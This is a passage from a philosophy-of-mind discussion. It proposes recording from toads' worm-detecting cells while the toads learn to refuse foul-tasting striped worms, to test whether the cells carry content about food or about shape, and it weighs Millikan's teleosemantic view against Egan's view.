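Experiments could narrow down these finer contents. Toads are good subjects because they can learn to refuse prey, and after a few stings they leave bumblebees alone. An experimenter could give toads edible plain worms and foul-tasting striped ones while recording from the cells that respond to worm-like things. If the cells stopped responding to striped worms once the toads had learned to refuse them, experience would have tuned the cells to food. If the cells kept responding while some later stage stopped the toad from striking, they would be tuned to shape, and the information about food would come in elsewhere. Either result would hold regardless of what the experimenter was trying to explain.

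Theorists' reactions would matter just as much. If those who say "food" and those who say "worm-like thing" came to agree once they knew what the cells do, facts about the toad rather than the scientist's purpose would have settled the question, and Egan would be wrong about this case. But Millikan's followers might still say "food" even if the cells responded only to shape, because such cells persisted by helping toads feed. If the two sides still disagreed once they knew every causal and historical fact about the toad, it would be hard to say what fact they disagreed about, and Egan's view would be the natural explanation.
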